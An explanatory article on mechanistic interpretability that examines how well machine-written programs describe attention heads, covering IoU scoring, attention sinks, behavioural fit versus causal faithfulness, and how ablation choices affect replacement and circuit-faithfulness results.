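# Testing machine-written programs for network components: behavioural fit and causal faithfulness

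## What a program for a network component claims

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through long chains of arithmetic, using numbers called weights that are set by training. Anyone who has the weights can inspect every step of that arithmetic and still learn almost nothing about what the network is doing. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that works on this problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers often pick one component of the network, try to work out what it does, and write a description of it. For years people wrote these descriptions in English. Language models can now write them too, and can write them as short computer programs.

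Whether a program for a network component explains that component depends on what its author means to claim with it. The program is easy to misread because it runs, often produces the right numbers, and looks like an explanation.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a type of network that handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The network first converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that many of these studies use because it is small enough to analyse in detail, the list has 768 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in this model. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them, so each token position carries a running total, called the residual stream, from the first layer to the last. After the last layer,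 the network converts this total into a probability for every possible next token.

Each layer contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron) and attention heads. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Only the attention heads move information from one token to another. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, twelve in each layer.

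A head works in steps. From the vector at each position it computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To get the weight with which token i draws on token j, it takes the dot product of i's query and j's key and divides by the square root of d, the length of a key. A function called softmax then turns the scores for each token i into positive weights that add up to 1. With all the queries stacked into a matrix Q and all the keys into a matrix K, the whole calculation fits on one line:

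A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

The matrix A is the head's attention pattern. In models that generate text from left to right, a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so every entry above the diagonal of A is zero. Finally, the head averages the value vectors using the weights in A, multiplies each average by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

An attention head determines which tokens each token draws information from (the pattern) and what information it takes from them (the values). A program that reproduces the pattern, even perfectly, covers only the first part.

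### Why write it in code

Take the sentence "this head attends to the previous token". It is a perfectly good description of a kind of head that researchers do find, and it leaves a lot open. How much weight goes to the previous token: all of it, or most? What happens at the first token, which has no predecessor? A program has to settle these things, because it must return a number for every pair of tokens:

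```python
def pattern(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    A[0, 0] = 1.0
    for i in range(1, n):
        A[i, i - 1] = 1.0
    return A
```

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write programs for attention heads. They argue that natural-language descriptions can be ambiguous and hard to formalise, whereas a program can run on new text, be scored against the head's real attention pattern, and replace the head while the rest of the network runs as usual.

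None of this makes the program true of the network. A precise description can be precisely wrong.

### Three claims

Suppose someone hands over a program and presents it as a description of a certain head. They could mean any of the following:

1. On ordinary inputs, the program gives the same outputs as the head.
2. With the program running in the head's place, the network behaves as it did before.
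3. The steps inside the program correspond to states inside the network.

Agreement of outputs is usually called behavioural fit. It is the easiest of these claims to check, by running the program and the head on a sample of text and comparing their outputs. A good score supports a claim only about the kind of text sampled, so a program that scores well on children's stories still has to be tested on legal contracts before anyone can claim that it fits there.

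If a program fit a component perfectly on every input, replacing the component with it would change nothing downstream, and a claim about replacement would add nothing to a claim about fit. But fit is hardly ever perfect, so a claim about replacement is a claim that the later layers are not sensitive to the program's remaining errors. Small errors can still disrupt the network if they fall in the one place that matters, while replacement can go smoothly despite large errors if the rest of the network barely uses the head's output. In the second case, the smooth replacement is not evidence for the program. The list is therefore only roughly in order of strength, and someone who wants to claim replacement should still report the fit.

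Behavioural fit and replacement depend only on a program's output, so it is a different sort of claim to say that the program's inner steps correspond to the network's. The programs that Hayes and colleagues collected take a raw sentence as input and may call an ordinary grammar parser from a software library. A head's input is the residual stream, and it has no access to raw sentences or software libraries. A program that finds the subject of the sentence with a parser and puts all the attention weight on that word could still fit the head well and replace it without damage. Claiming that its steps also match the network's means claiming that the vectors feeding the head contain a state that marks a word as the subject, and that moving this mark to another word would move the attention with it. This correspondence is called causal faithfulness, and only an intervention inside the network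 can establish it.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines the difference between behavioural fit and causal faithfulness formally. It treats both the network and the program as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for how each depends on the others. A model of behaviour alone has two variables, an input and the output it causes. A claim of faithfulness adds variables between these two and matches each to a stated place in the network. This is roughly what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level of explanation, which lies between the wiring and the input-output function. Geiger and colleagues warn that an algorithm is a "just-so" story if it isn't matched to the network. An earlier paper from the same line of work, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), distinguishes the reasoning a network might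 use to achieve its behaviour from the reasoning it does use.

### Two programs that add three digits

The gap between "might" and "does" is easiest to see when the behaviour is completely known. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced such a case, in which a network takes three digits, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. Suppose the network never makes a mistake. Here are two programs for it.

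```python
def program_a(a, b, c):
    s = a + b
    return s + c

def program_b(a, b, c):
    t = b + c
    return a + t
```

On the input (1, 2, 3), program A computes 3 as an intermediate value and program B computes 5, but both return 6. Testing them on all 1,000 possible inputs would not distinguish them, because both would score 1,000 out of 1,000. Replacing the entire network with either program would not distinguish them either, because their outputs are the same, and so is everything that depends on those outputs.

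These are two of many candidates. A third program could add a and c first, and a fourth could skip addition and look the answer up in a table with a thousand rows. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that any task has infinitely many programs that solve it, since one can always insert useless steps into a program that works.

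In a network, the difference between programs A and B is real, not just a matter of how the sum is written. If the network runs A, some internal state depends on a and b but not on c, and a and b affect the answer through that state. If it runs B, there is a similar state for b and c. We can tell the two programs apart by setting such a state to a different value and observing the answer. This needs some care, and a later section describes the procedure.

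Pîslar and colleagues carried out the experiment on a real network. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it added three numbers between 1 and 10 without error, and then looked for the partial sums layer by layer. Through layer 4 they could still find each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11 they could find only the total. In between, the sum of the first two numbers matched the network better than the sum of either other pair. They suggest this is probably because GPT-2 processes text in order, so when it reaches the second number, the first is available and the third isn't. This would favour program A, but the match was only partial, and they conclude that the network represents different quantities for different inputs. An experiment can therefore test whether a network follows program A or B, but it may find that A fits only partly and only for some inputs.

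Philosophers use the term "multiple realizability" when quite different mechanisms can carry out the same function. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) argues that, for this reason, a match in behaviour between language models and people can overstate how far one explains the other.

### What behavioural fit is enough for

Many purposes don't require choosing between A and B. Both programs correctly predict what the adding network will output for (4, 4, 9). The choice is also unnecessary for summarising what a system does on its usual inputs, spotting a bias in it, or comparing two systems. Although Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues care about faithfulness, they hold that how much is needed depends on the use: for safety reasons an interpretation might have to be perfect on some inputs, while faithfulness matters less on others.

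Some people want a program only to reproduce a network's behaviour. *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, a Stanford student project by Tey and Jiang, gives the practical reasons. An account of a network's internals has to be redone for each new network, may not resemble any algorithm a person would recognise, and requires access to the weights, which the owners of many deployed systems don't give. A program that imitates the outputs needs only queries. In one test, Tey and Jiang asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether to buy a house, given its cost, floor area and distance from a school. They recovered a rule a few lines long: yes if the house costs less than 150,000, has more than 1,000 square feet and lies more than 0.2 from the school. The rule matched 87% of the answers on houses it had not been fitted to. It is a handy summary, but the 87% is hard to judge without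 the score of a program that always answers "no". Tey and Jiang also write that the result reveals the model to be applying a conjunctive rule with specific thresholds. If they mean this as a statement about Gemini's workings, they are claiming faithfulness with only behavioural fit as evidence. Elsewhere they are more careful, and suggest using a recovered program as a hypothesis for someone with access to the internals to test.

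A stronger case comes from psychology. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers from a few pairs of coloured grids the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, they gave a language model a correct program for the puzzle, had it propose edits to a few lines, and kept an edited program only if running it produced exactly that wrong answer. The edited programs reproduced 49% of 7,402 wrong attempts by people, with fewer than three edited lines on average, and between 51% and 63% of the wrong attempts by two open-weight reasoning models, one of them run at three levels of effort. Chance edits don't easily reproduce these errors. When LeGris and colleagues tried every possible single-line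 change to the programs for the training puzzles, more than 16 million in total, the changes reproduced about 26% of the human errors on those puzzles, half as many as the language model's edits did.

With thousands of such programs, they could look for what wrong rules have in common. The programs behind human errors on the training puzzles were 19% shorter than the correct ones. Their editing procedure tends to shorten programs anyway, so they also ran it on correct answers, which shortened those programs by 5%. About a fifth of the human errors they could reproduce came from rules that fit some of the example pairs but failed on others, as if the solver had settled for a rule that was good enough.

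Nobody can run a replacement test on a person, so behaviour is the only evidence for the human half of this comparison. The problem of programs A and B arises here too, because the typical wrong answer had two different programs that produce it, and a quarter of wrong answers had four or more. LeGris and colleagues keep all of these programs and say that the method does not by itself describe how a person or a model arrived at a rule. The ambiguity mostly does not affect their findings, which compare the whole collection of programs with a control and do not depend on identifying the true program for any given answer.

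Instrumentalists about science offer a philosophical argument for this side too. They hold that theories are for predicting what we can observe, and that a theory is not defective if its inner parts correspond to nothing. On that view, no program can be better than one that keeps predicting correctly. But a program that has predicted correctly so far may not continue to do so.

### What needs more

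Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as acceptable or unacceptable. They built the training data so that two rules gave the same answer on every string: "there are as many opening as closing brackets" and "the brackets are properly nested". All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on further strings of this kind, so a program that just counts brackets would agree with each of them at least 99% of the time. The researchers then tested the networks on strings where the rules disagree, such as a closing bracket followed by an opening one, where the counts match but the nesting is wrong. Some networks accepted these strings and others rejected them. A small group, all with a single layer, classified them by the first bracket alone. These networks cannot have been using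 that rule on the familiar strings, because it gets half of the unacceptable ones wrong. The counting program is therefore a poor description of many of the 270 networks despite its near-perfect fit on the familiar strings, and that fit cannot be used to identify which ones.

This also happens on tasks other than brackets. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) tested simplified stand-ins for trained networks, made for instance by keeping only the main directions in a head's queries and keys. The stand-ins behaved much like the originals on familiar data but differed from them on unfamiliar data, including code in programming languages absent from the networks' training data. The original often performed better on the new data than its stand-in's results would indicate.

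Li and colleagues have evidence that predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs doesn't require full causal faithfulness. From their networks' attention patterns on ordinary strings, they could forecast fairly reliably which networks would follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. Yet when they disabled the heads with those patterns, some of those heads turned out to have been working against the rule, so the obvious causal explanation for the forecast was wrong. They accept this, and describe their aim as instrumentalist. Their result is of limited help to someone with a single program for a single component, for two reasons. The forecasts relied on the inside of the network, so behavioural fit alone was still not enough. They also established that the patterns were informative by using a population of networks trained on the same task, which a person studying one deployed model doesn't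 have.

Faithfulness is hard to do without when someone wants to change one step inside a network and have the later steps follow from it. Someone who only wants to replace a head with code needs a successful replacement, and the steps inside the code can be anything. In the three-digit example, suppose an engineer edits the adding network so that its partial sum can never exceed 9. On the input (7, 8, 1) the unedited network returns 16. If the network runs program A, the partial sum is 7 + 8 = 15, the edit cuts it to 9, and the answer becomes 10. If it runs program B, the partial sum is 8 + 1 = 9, the edit does nothing, and the answer is still 16. Even if the engineer had checked program A against all thousand inputs and found no errors, they would have no grounds for expecting one result over the other.

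## Generating candidate programs and scoring their fit

People can write several programs for adding three digits by hand because they know the task. An attention head has no such task description, and a single model can have hundreds of heads, so Hayes and colleagues automate the search. A language model writes candidate programs for each head, which are then ranked by IoU, a measure of overlap. All of their claims about fit depend on this measure.

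### The pipeline

They ran the search on four models. GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B generate text from left to right. BERT-base, an older model, learned to fill in hidden words, so its heads can attend forwards as well as backwards. For each head, the procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on randomly chosen text from TinyStories, a collection of short, simple children's stories, and record the head's attention patterns.
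2. Summarise the patterns in a prompt, mainly by listing the strongest weights and the tokens they connect.
3. Ask a language model for a set of Python programs that take only the text of a sentence and return an attention pattern for it.
4. Score each program by IoU against the patterns the head really produced.
5. Have the language model revise its programs once.
6. Rank the programs again on text held out from the earlier steps, and keep the best.

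The final library holds 1,664 programs, as many as there are heads in the four models combined (144 each in GPT-2 and BERT-base, 704 in TinyLlama and 672 in Llama-3.2-3B). Hayes and colleagues match each head with the program in the library that scores highest on it, which may not be the one written for that head.

The summary in step 2 limits what the later steps can find. The language model has no access to the head, so it can only explain what is in the prompt. If the prompt lists only the strongest weights, the model gets no information about the weak ones, even those that follow a perfectly regular rule. The prompt in Hayes and colleagues' appendix samples weights by percentile, which should include some of the weaker ones.

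The generated programs are ordinary, readable code. *ViewLLM*, a 2025 project page by Hayes, Andreas and Li, gives three complete examples from an earlier stage of the work. One program attends from each token to the next. Another spreads each token's weight evenly over the punctuation marks after it. Both put weight on later tokens, so they suit a model like BERT but cannot fit a head in GPT-2. The third runs a grammar parser on the sentence and links each word to the words that depend on it.

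The parser program wrongly assumes that a sentence has as many tokens as words, apart from a special token at the start. The parser numbers words, but the attention pattern has a row for every token, so when the tokenizer splits a long word in two, every later link lands one position too early. The last word's row then stays empty, and the program divides zero by zero. On such sentences, the program could fit a head badly even if the head followed grammar closely, so a low score can result from a coding error as well as from a wrong hypothesis.

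### What IoU measures

IoU is short for intersection over union. To compute it, take the head's pattern A and the program's pattern B, both for the same sentence. At each entry, note the smaller of the two weights and the larger. Then add up all the smaller ones and divide by the sum of all the larger ones:

IoU = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Bᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Bᵢⱼ)

The result is 1 if the patterns are identical and 0 if they never put weight in the same place. As an example, here is an invented head on the three tokens "The cat sat", compared with the program that always attends to the previous token:

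| Row | Head | Program | Sum of smaller weights | Sum of larger weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| cat | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| sat | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The smaller weights add up to 2.5 and the larger ones to 3.5, so the IoU is 2.5 / 3.5, or about 0.71.

In each row of the table, the two sums add up to 2. This always happens, because the smaller and larger weight at an entry are just the head's weight and the program's weight in some order, and each pattern's row sums to 1. It gives the score a simple meaning. Let t be the share of weight that the program puts in the wrong place, averaged over rows. The part of a row that the two patterns share is then 1 − t on average, which is the sum of the smaller weights. The sum of the larger ones must be 2 − (1 − t), or 1 + t. Therefore

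IoU = (1 − t) / (1 + t), and turned round, t = (1 − IoU) / (1 + IoU).

In the example, the program misplaces 0, 0.2 and 0.3 of the weight in the three rows. The average is 0.167, and 0.833 / 1.167 is 0.71 again. Some other values:

| IoU | Share of attention misplaced |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 43% |
| 0.61 | 24% |
| 0.70 | 18% |
| 0.79 | 12% |
| 0.90 | 5% |

An IoU of 0.70 therefore means that the program gets about 82% of the attention right. The IoU is lower than that percentage because every misplaced bit of weight counts twice, once as missing from where the head put it and once as extra where the program put it.

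The conversion from IoU to the share of attention misplaced is exact for a single sentence, but it gives a slightly low figure when applied to a mean IoU over many heads or sentences. For example, if one program fits its head perfectly and another scores 0.40 on a second head, the mean IoU is 0.70, which converts to about 18%. The two programs actually misplace 0% and 43%, an average of 21%. Because the conversion curve is convex, it never overestimates the average, so a mean IoU of 0.70 implies that programs misplace at least about 18% on average.

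In a left-to-right model, every valid program also gets the first row right, because the first token can only attend to itself. Without that row, the example above would score 1.5 / 2.5, or 0.60, instead of 0.71. The difference is this large because the example has only three tokens. In a 20-token sentence, a program that scores 0.60 on the other rows scores about 0.62 overall.

### How well the programs fit

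Hayes and colleagues report inconsistent figures for the fit. The abstract on the paper's listing page gives an average IoU above 75%, with fewer than 1,000 programs, while the abstract of the latest version, dated 6 October 2026, gives a median "as high as 70%". The main text gives means of 69%, 74% and 79% for the three left-to-right models. An appendix gives averages of 0.61 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for TinyLlama, both below the lowest mean in the main text, so the two sets of averages can't come from the same scores.

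The sensible figure to use is probably 0.70, from the newest abstract, though the mean for a given model could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.70, a typical program misplaces a bit under a fifth of the head's attention, which is a decent result for a few lines of code with no access to the network's internal states.

It is also only an average. Hayes and colleagues write that a substantial fraction of heads score below 0.40, which means that even the best program in the library misplaces more than 43% of their attention. BERT-base does worst, with low scores for most of its heads. Hayes and colleagues suspect that filling in hidden words using context from both sides requires more varied and abstract programs than predicting the next token does. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small set of programs recurs across nearly all layers, which they interpret as a sign that the library has the right family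 of programs for most heads but lacks the specific variant. They also observe that many high-scoring programs aren't particularly complex.

Hayes and colleagues compare scores with a random and a uniform baseline, which they plot without printing the values. In a 20-token sentence, a pattern that spreads each row evenly over all the tokens available scores about 0.10 against a head that puts all its weight on one token per row. It scores 1 against a head that also spreads its weight evenly. Beating the uniform baseline is therefore meaningful for a sharply focused head but barely so for a diffuse one. Neither a random nor a uniform pattern is a strong baseline for a head that puts most of its weight on the first token.

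### When the first token takes most of the weight

Many heads place most of their attention weight on a token called an attention sink, with little effect on their output. Each row of attention weights must add up to 1, so the sink receives the weight when the head's function does not apply.

Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token and 0.1 on the token that matters, say the subject of the sentence. This program ignores the sentence altogether:

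```python
def first_token(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    A[:, 0] = 1.0
    return A
```

On such a row the smaller weights add up to 0.9 and the larger ones to 1.1, so the program scores 0.82. That is higher than any of the means that Hayes and colleagues report, and the program contains nothing about subjects. The comparison with other programs is worse:

| Weight on first token | Weight on the subject | Weight on a wrong token | IoU |
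|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The third program identifies the subject correctly and errs only in giving it slightly too much weight. It scores the same as a program that never looks for a subject and a program that picks the wrong word. The last program contains only the correct rule, yet it scores far lower than the others. A search that ranked these five candidates by IoU would not place the third above the first, and it would discard the last two.

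The first-token program also gets 0.82 on a head that gives the first token all its weight in nine rows out of ten and does something else in the tenth, because the average share misplaced is again 0.1. Hayes and colleagues report similar cases in Llama-3.2-3B, where heads that share a cluster of programs can behave quite differently. Many mostly attend to the first token but occasionally do some other job, and that job may be the reason the head exists.

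IoU is still a valid measure of overlap in attention. The first-token program places 90% of the attention correctly, but the amount of attention is not a reliable guide to its importance.

### What the program leaves out

The program supplies only the attention weights. The value vectors and the head's final matrix still come from the trained network, and they determine what the head moves and how much of it.

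That explains how the small weight in the example can matter more than the large one. Suppose that after the final matrix, the first token's vector has length 0.1 and the subject's has length 5. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 scale these lengths to 0.09 and 0.5. The first-token program leaves out the subject's larger contribution and still scores 0.82.

One remedy is to measure how much the head moves between tokens rather than how it divides its attention. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *HeadVis*, a tool from the AI company Anthropic for inspecting heads. They select the pairs of tokens between which a head moves the largest vectors and look for regularities among them. A scorer could likewise weight each entry of the two attention patterns by the size of the vector moved, so that a sink would count for very little.

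A program for a head's attention pattern describes where the head attends but not what it copies from there, which also limits how much the program can explain. In Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues studied an induction head, which continues repeated text: after "A B … A", it attends from the second A to B and predicts that B comes next. This one worked on rhymes. From the word "gleam" it attended to the line break after "dream", because both words have an "ee" sound. It then copied what was there, just as a literal induction head does. Since the head was unusual only in where it attended, a good program for its attention pattern would explain most of what is interesting about it. For a head that always attends to the previous token, the program is trivial and doesn't show whether the head copies the word, its grammatical number or something else.

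A program that works from the text alone also misses whatever earlier layers have added to the residual stream. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an earlier "a" with a weight of 0.87. Nothing about the word "a" explains this. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written information about Zambia into the "a" position. The later head seems to pick out places that don't fit with each other, such as Ivory Coast and Zambia in this passage. When they changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. When they substituted each of the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27.

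A Python program could in principle reproduce this, but it would need a list of which names belong to which countries and a rule for where the earlier head stores its information. A language model given a list of strong weights between words is unlikely to produce either, and would more likely treat the link from "Ivory" to "a" as noise. Heads like this may account for some of the low scores. Luger and colleagues find that attention patterns are generally harder to interpret in the middle layers than in the early ones.

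A program's score also depends on the choice of text. Another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 was known for attending from one line break to an earlier one, as part of working out the width of a line. On a broad sample of text, Luger and colleagues found that it also joined the pieces of long words that the tokenizer had split, and the two pieces of a year, such as "1" and "776". Children's stories contain few years, so a program fitted to them would probably miss the last behaviour without losing any score. The head attends strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986, so the obvious rule, covering all years, would be wrong even if the sample included years. Luger and colleagues discovered this range by trying one year after another in the same sentence, after being unable to tell it from the head's attention patterns.

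A head with three unrelated behaviours needs a program with three parts, or three programs. The *ViewLLM* page gives a simple way to combine programs, using linear regression to fit a weighted sum of their patterns to the head's pattern. This could also handle the sink, with a weight of 0.9 for the first-token program and 0.1 for the program that finds the subject. However, the weights are tuned to the head, and with enough programs, some combination will fit almost any pattern.

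### Scoring descriptions in prose

Before these programs existed, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) graded machine-written explanations in English in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. The explanations described the neurons of GPT-2, which are the individual numbers inside its MLPs. GPT-4 wrote a sentence about what made each neuron activate, and OpenAI released such descriptions for all 307,200 neurons.

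A sentence can't be run like a program, so Bills and colleagues needed a second step, called simulation. They gave a language model the description and some text, and asked it to predict how strongly the neuron would activate at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so a perfect prediction gets 1 and a useless one gets about 0. OpenAI acknowledged, in a summary that AI Singapore reposted in 2024, that the "vast majority" of the descriptions scored poorly.

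A high simulation score is also weak evidence that a description is accurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues took the highest-scoring descriptions, covering the top 0.6% of neurons, and tested them as predictions of when each neuron fires. Precision was 0.64, so the neuron failed to fire in about a third of the cases where its description implied it would. They also intervened on the neurons to check whether these carried the concept in the description, and found little to no causal effect.

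Part of the reason is that simulation overrates broad descriptions. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a unit that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "activates on the word stop" has high recall because it covers every case in which the unit activates, but low precision because it also covers "bus stop". If the unit activates on most of the test sentences, nearly every "stop" in them follows "don't" or "won't", so the description almost never makes a wrong prediction.

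Unlike recall, IoU penalizes a label that is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), which puts common scoring measures through sanity checks, has a similar example of a neuron that activates only on pets, where recall fails to separate "pet" from "animal". Suppose the neuron activates on three of six pictures, and five of the six show animals. "Animal" covers all three active pictures, so its recall is 1, the same as for "pet". The IoU of "pet" is also 1, but the IoU of "animal" is 3/5 because the union includes two pictures that don't activate the neuron.

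IoU works well in the pets example because every picture counts the same, so each mistake lowers a wrong description's score. It works badly with attention sinks because the weights in an attention row sum to 1. When the sink takes 0.9, all possible mistakes about the other tokens share the remaining 0.1. Correlation would not help here, since for a row of ten tokens with 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the subject, the correlation between the head and the first-token program is 0.99.

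Programs have one clear advantage over prose descriptions because they can be run instead of simulated. A simulation score depends on the description, the language model that interprets it, the wording of the prompt and the choice of test sentences. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) examines such choices for descriptions of features, which are directions in a network's activations that researchers study in place of single neurons. Its central finding is that these choices dominate the variance in scores. The paper also covers two alternatives that need less computation than simulation. In detection, the language model decides only whether a whole passage contains the feature, while in fuzzing it judges marked tokens within a passage. Both still rely on a language model as the judge. A fixed program without random steps returns the same pattern every time it runs on a given text, so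 its score on that text reflects the program rather than a language model's interpretation of it.

The choice of text matters as much for scoring programs as for scoring prose descriptions. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) tests for this directly with a control. It trains a small language model to predict, from a description and a snippet of text, which tokens a feature activates on, then trains the same model again with the description left blank. The second model can rely only on regularities in the snippets (the active token might usually sit near the middle, for example), so only the difference between the two scores can be credited to the description.

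For attention heads, the first-token program is the equivalent of the blank description, because it contains no information about any particular head. If it scores 0.82 on a head and a more elaborate program scores 0.85, the elaborate program improves on it by 0.03. If the first-token program scores 0.15 on a head that attends to the previous token, and another program scores 0.85, the second program has found a real regularity. The published averages include both kinds of head.

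## Replacing the component with its program

A high IoU means that a program puts most of a head's attention in the right place, but it doesn't show whether the network can do without the rest. Running the network with the program in place of the head tests this directly.

### Running the network with the program in it

For an attention head, Hayes and colleagues do it like this:

1. Run the program on a piece of text to get an attention pattern.
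2. Run the network on the same text. At the head in question, discard the pattern that the head computes and use the program's pattern.
3. Let the head finish as usual, averaging its own value vectors with the new weights, and let the later layers run.
4. Compare the network's predictions with those of the unedited network.

To replace many heads, they substitute each head's pattern with its program's in the same run, starting with the head whose program has the highest IoU and working down the list. The remaining heads then compute their patterns from a residual stream that the programs have altered. The programs' patterns don't change, since they depend only on the text.

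The usual measure of damage is perplexity, which is low when the network gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. Over N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gave to token i on the basis of the tokens before it. A network that always split its probability evenly between ten tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10. If perplexity rises by 16%, from 10 to 11.6, the probability of the correct token has fallen by about 14% on (geometric) average.

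Hayes and colleagues measure perplexity on TinyStories, the collection they also used to derive the programs. For less familiar text, they count the correct answers to six sets of multiple-choice questions on topics such as school science and everyday cause and effect.

### Why a small change needs a comparison

Suppose replacing a head with a program raises perplexity by 5%. If the network barely uses the head, deleting it may raise perplexity by no more than that.

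So the change has to be set against the cost of removing the head, which researchers call ablation. Let L be the network's loss, the logarithm of its perplexity. A natural measure is the share of the removal cost that the program avoids:

share recovered = (L_removed − L_program) / (L_removed − L_original)

In a made-up example, the original network has a loss of 2.30, and replacing the head with the program raises it to 2.35, a 5% rise in perplexity. If removing the head raises the loss to 2.80, the program recovers 0.45 of that 0.50 increase, or 90%. If removing the head raises the loss only to 2.36, the program recovers 0.01 of the 0.06 increase, or 17%. The same 5% rise is therefore strong evidence for the program in the first case and almost none in the second.

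"Removing the head" doesn't quite have a definite meaning, and this only works if it does. The later layers use the vector that the head outputs, so the experimenter has to supply one in its place.

### What to put in the head's place

There are four common choices. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over some set of texts. Resample ablation uses the head's output on another text, chosen at random. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson (2024) introduce in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, uses the constant vector that does the least damage, found by gradient descent.

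They point out that a substitute can do harm in two ways. It deletes whatever the head's output conveyed about the current text, which is the effect an experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, GPT-2 small correctly completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to" with "John". If a head's output is replaced with its output on a sentence about other people, the later layers may treat the current sentence as if it were about those people. The resulting error is partly due to the wrong names, so it overstates how much the network needed the head.

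None of the four substitutes depends on the current text, so they all delete the same information. Any difference in damage must come from spoofing. The optimal constant gives a lower bound on the damage, because a substitute drawn at random from many vectors does on average at least as much harm as the best single vector. Li and Janson measured how far the usual methods exceed this bound, across the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John:

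| Ablation | What it supplies | Damage with the optimal constant, as a share of this method's damage (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | 11.1% |
| Resample | The output on another text | 17.7% |
| Mean | The average output | 33.0% |

For the typical component, then, about nine-tenths of what zero ablation measures is an artefact of supplying zeros.

A head may add much the same vector on every text, and the later layers were trained with that vector present. Zero ablation does badly because it removes the vector, which causes damage even if the head conveys nothing about the text.

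Mean ablation leaves the constant in place, but it may give later layers a value they never received in training. For example, if a head writes one vector for singular subjects and the opposite vector for plural ones, the average is close to zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists this kind of objection, and notes that mean ablation can change measured performance unpredictably and removes variation that the network may depend on. The paper uses mean ablation anyway, because a stricter test was much harder to satisfy.

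The average also depends on the texts used to compute it. If every text in the set calls for a name at the end, a head that signals "a name comes next" will look unimportant under mean ablation, because its average output still carries that signal. The optimal constant has the same problem, since it can carry whatever the test texts have in common. It also must be refitted for each component and task, and Li and Janson concede that it may not remove spoofing entirely.

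The choice of ablation can reverse a conclusion. In the invented example, where the program recovered 90%, suppose the damage of 0.50 from removing the component was measured with zero ablation. If replacing the component with the optimal constant did only 11.1% as much damage, or 0.056, then the program, with its damage of 0.05, would recover only about 10%.

### How far results depend on the choice

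Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined this problem for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that researchers believe produce some behaviour. The usual test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The paper's main example was a circuit in GPT-2 small for sentences like the one about Mary and John. Its discoverers had found that the circuit alone preserved 87% of the difference between the network's scores for the right and wrong names.

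Miller and colleagues varied the procedure. They got lower figures with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower figures when they ablated at every token position rather than only at those outside the circuit's description. They got higher figures when they cut the connections between components rather than disabling whole components. The version closest to the original hypothesis gave a median well above 100%, as if the circuit did the task better than the full network.

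Even the order of averaging changed the result. Suppose the full network's score difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's total by the network's gives 4/4.1, or 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average about 540%. Some real prompts had percentages in the tens of thousands.

They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. In one of their examples, a compiler built a tiny transformer from a known program that reports what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One connection supplies only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so it counts the connection as part of the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the information with an identical copy, so it counts the connection as unnecessary. Both results are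 correct because the two ablations test different things.

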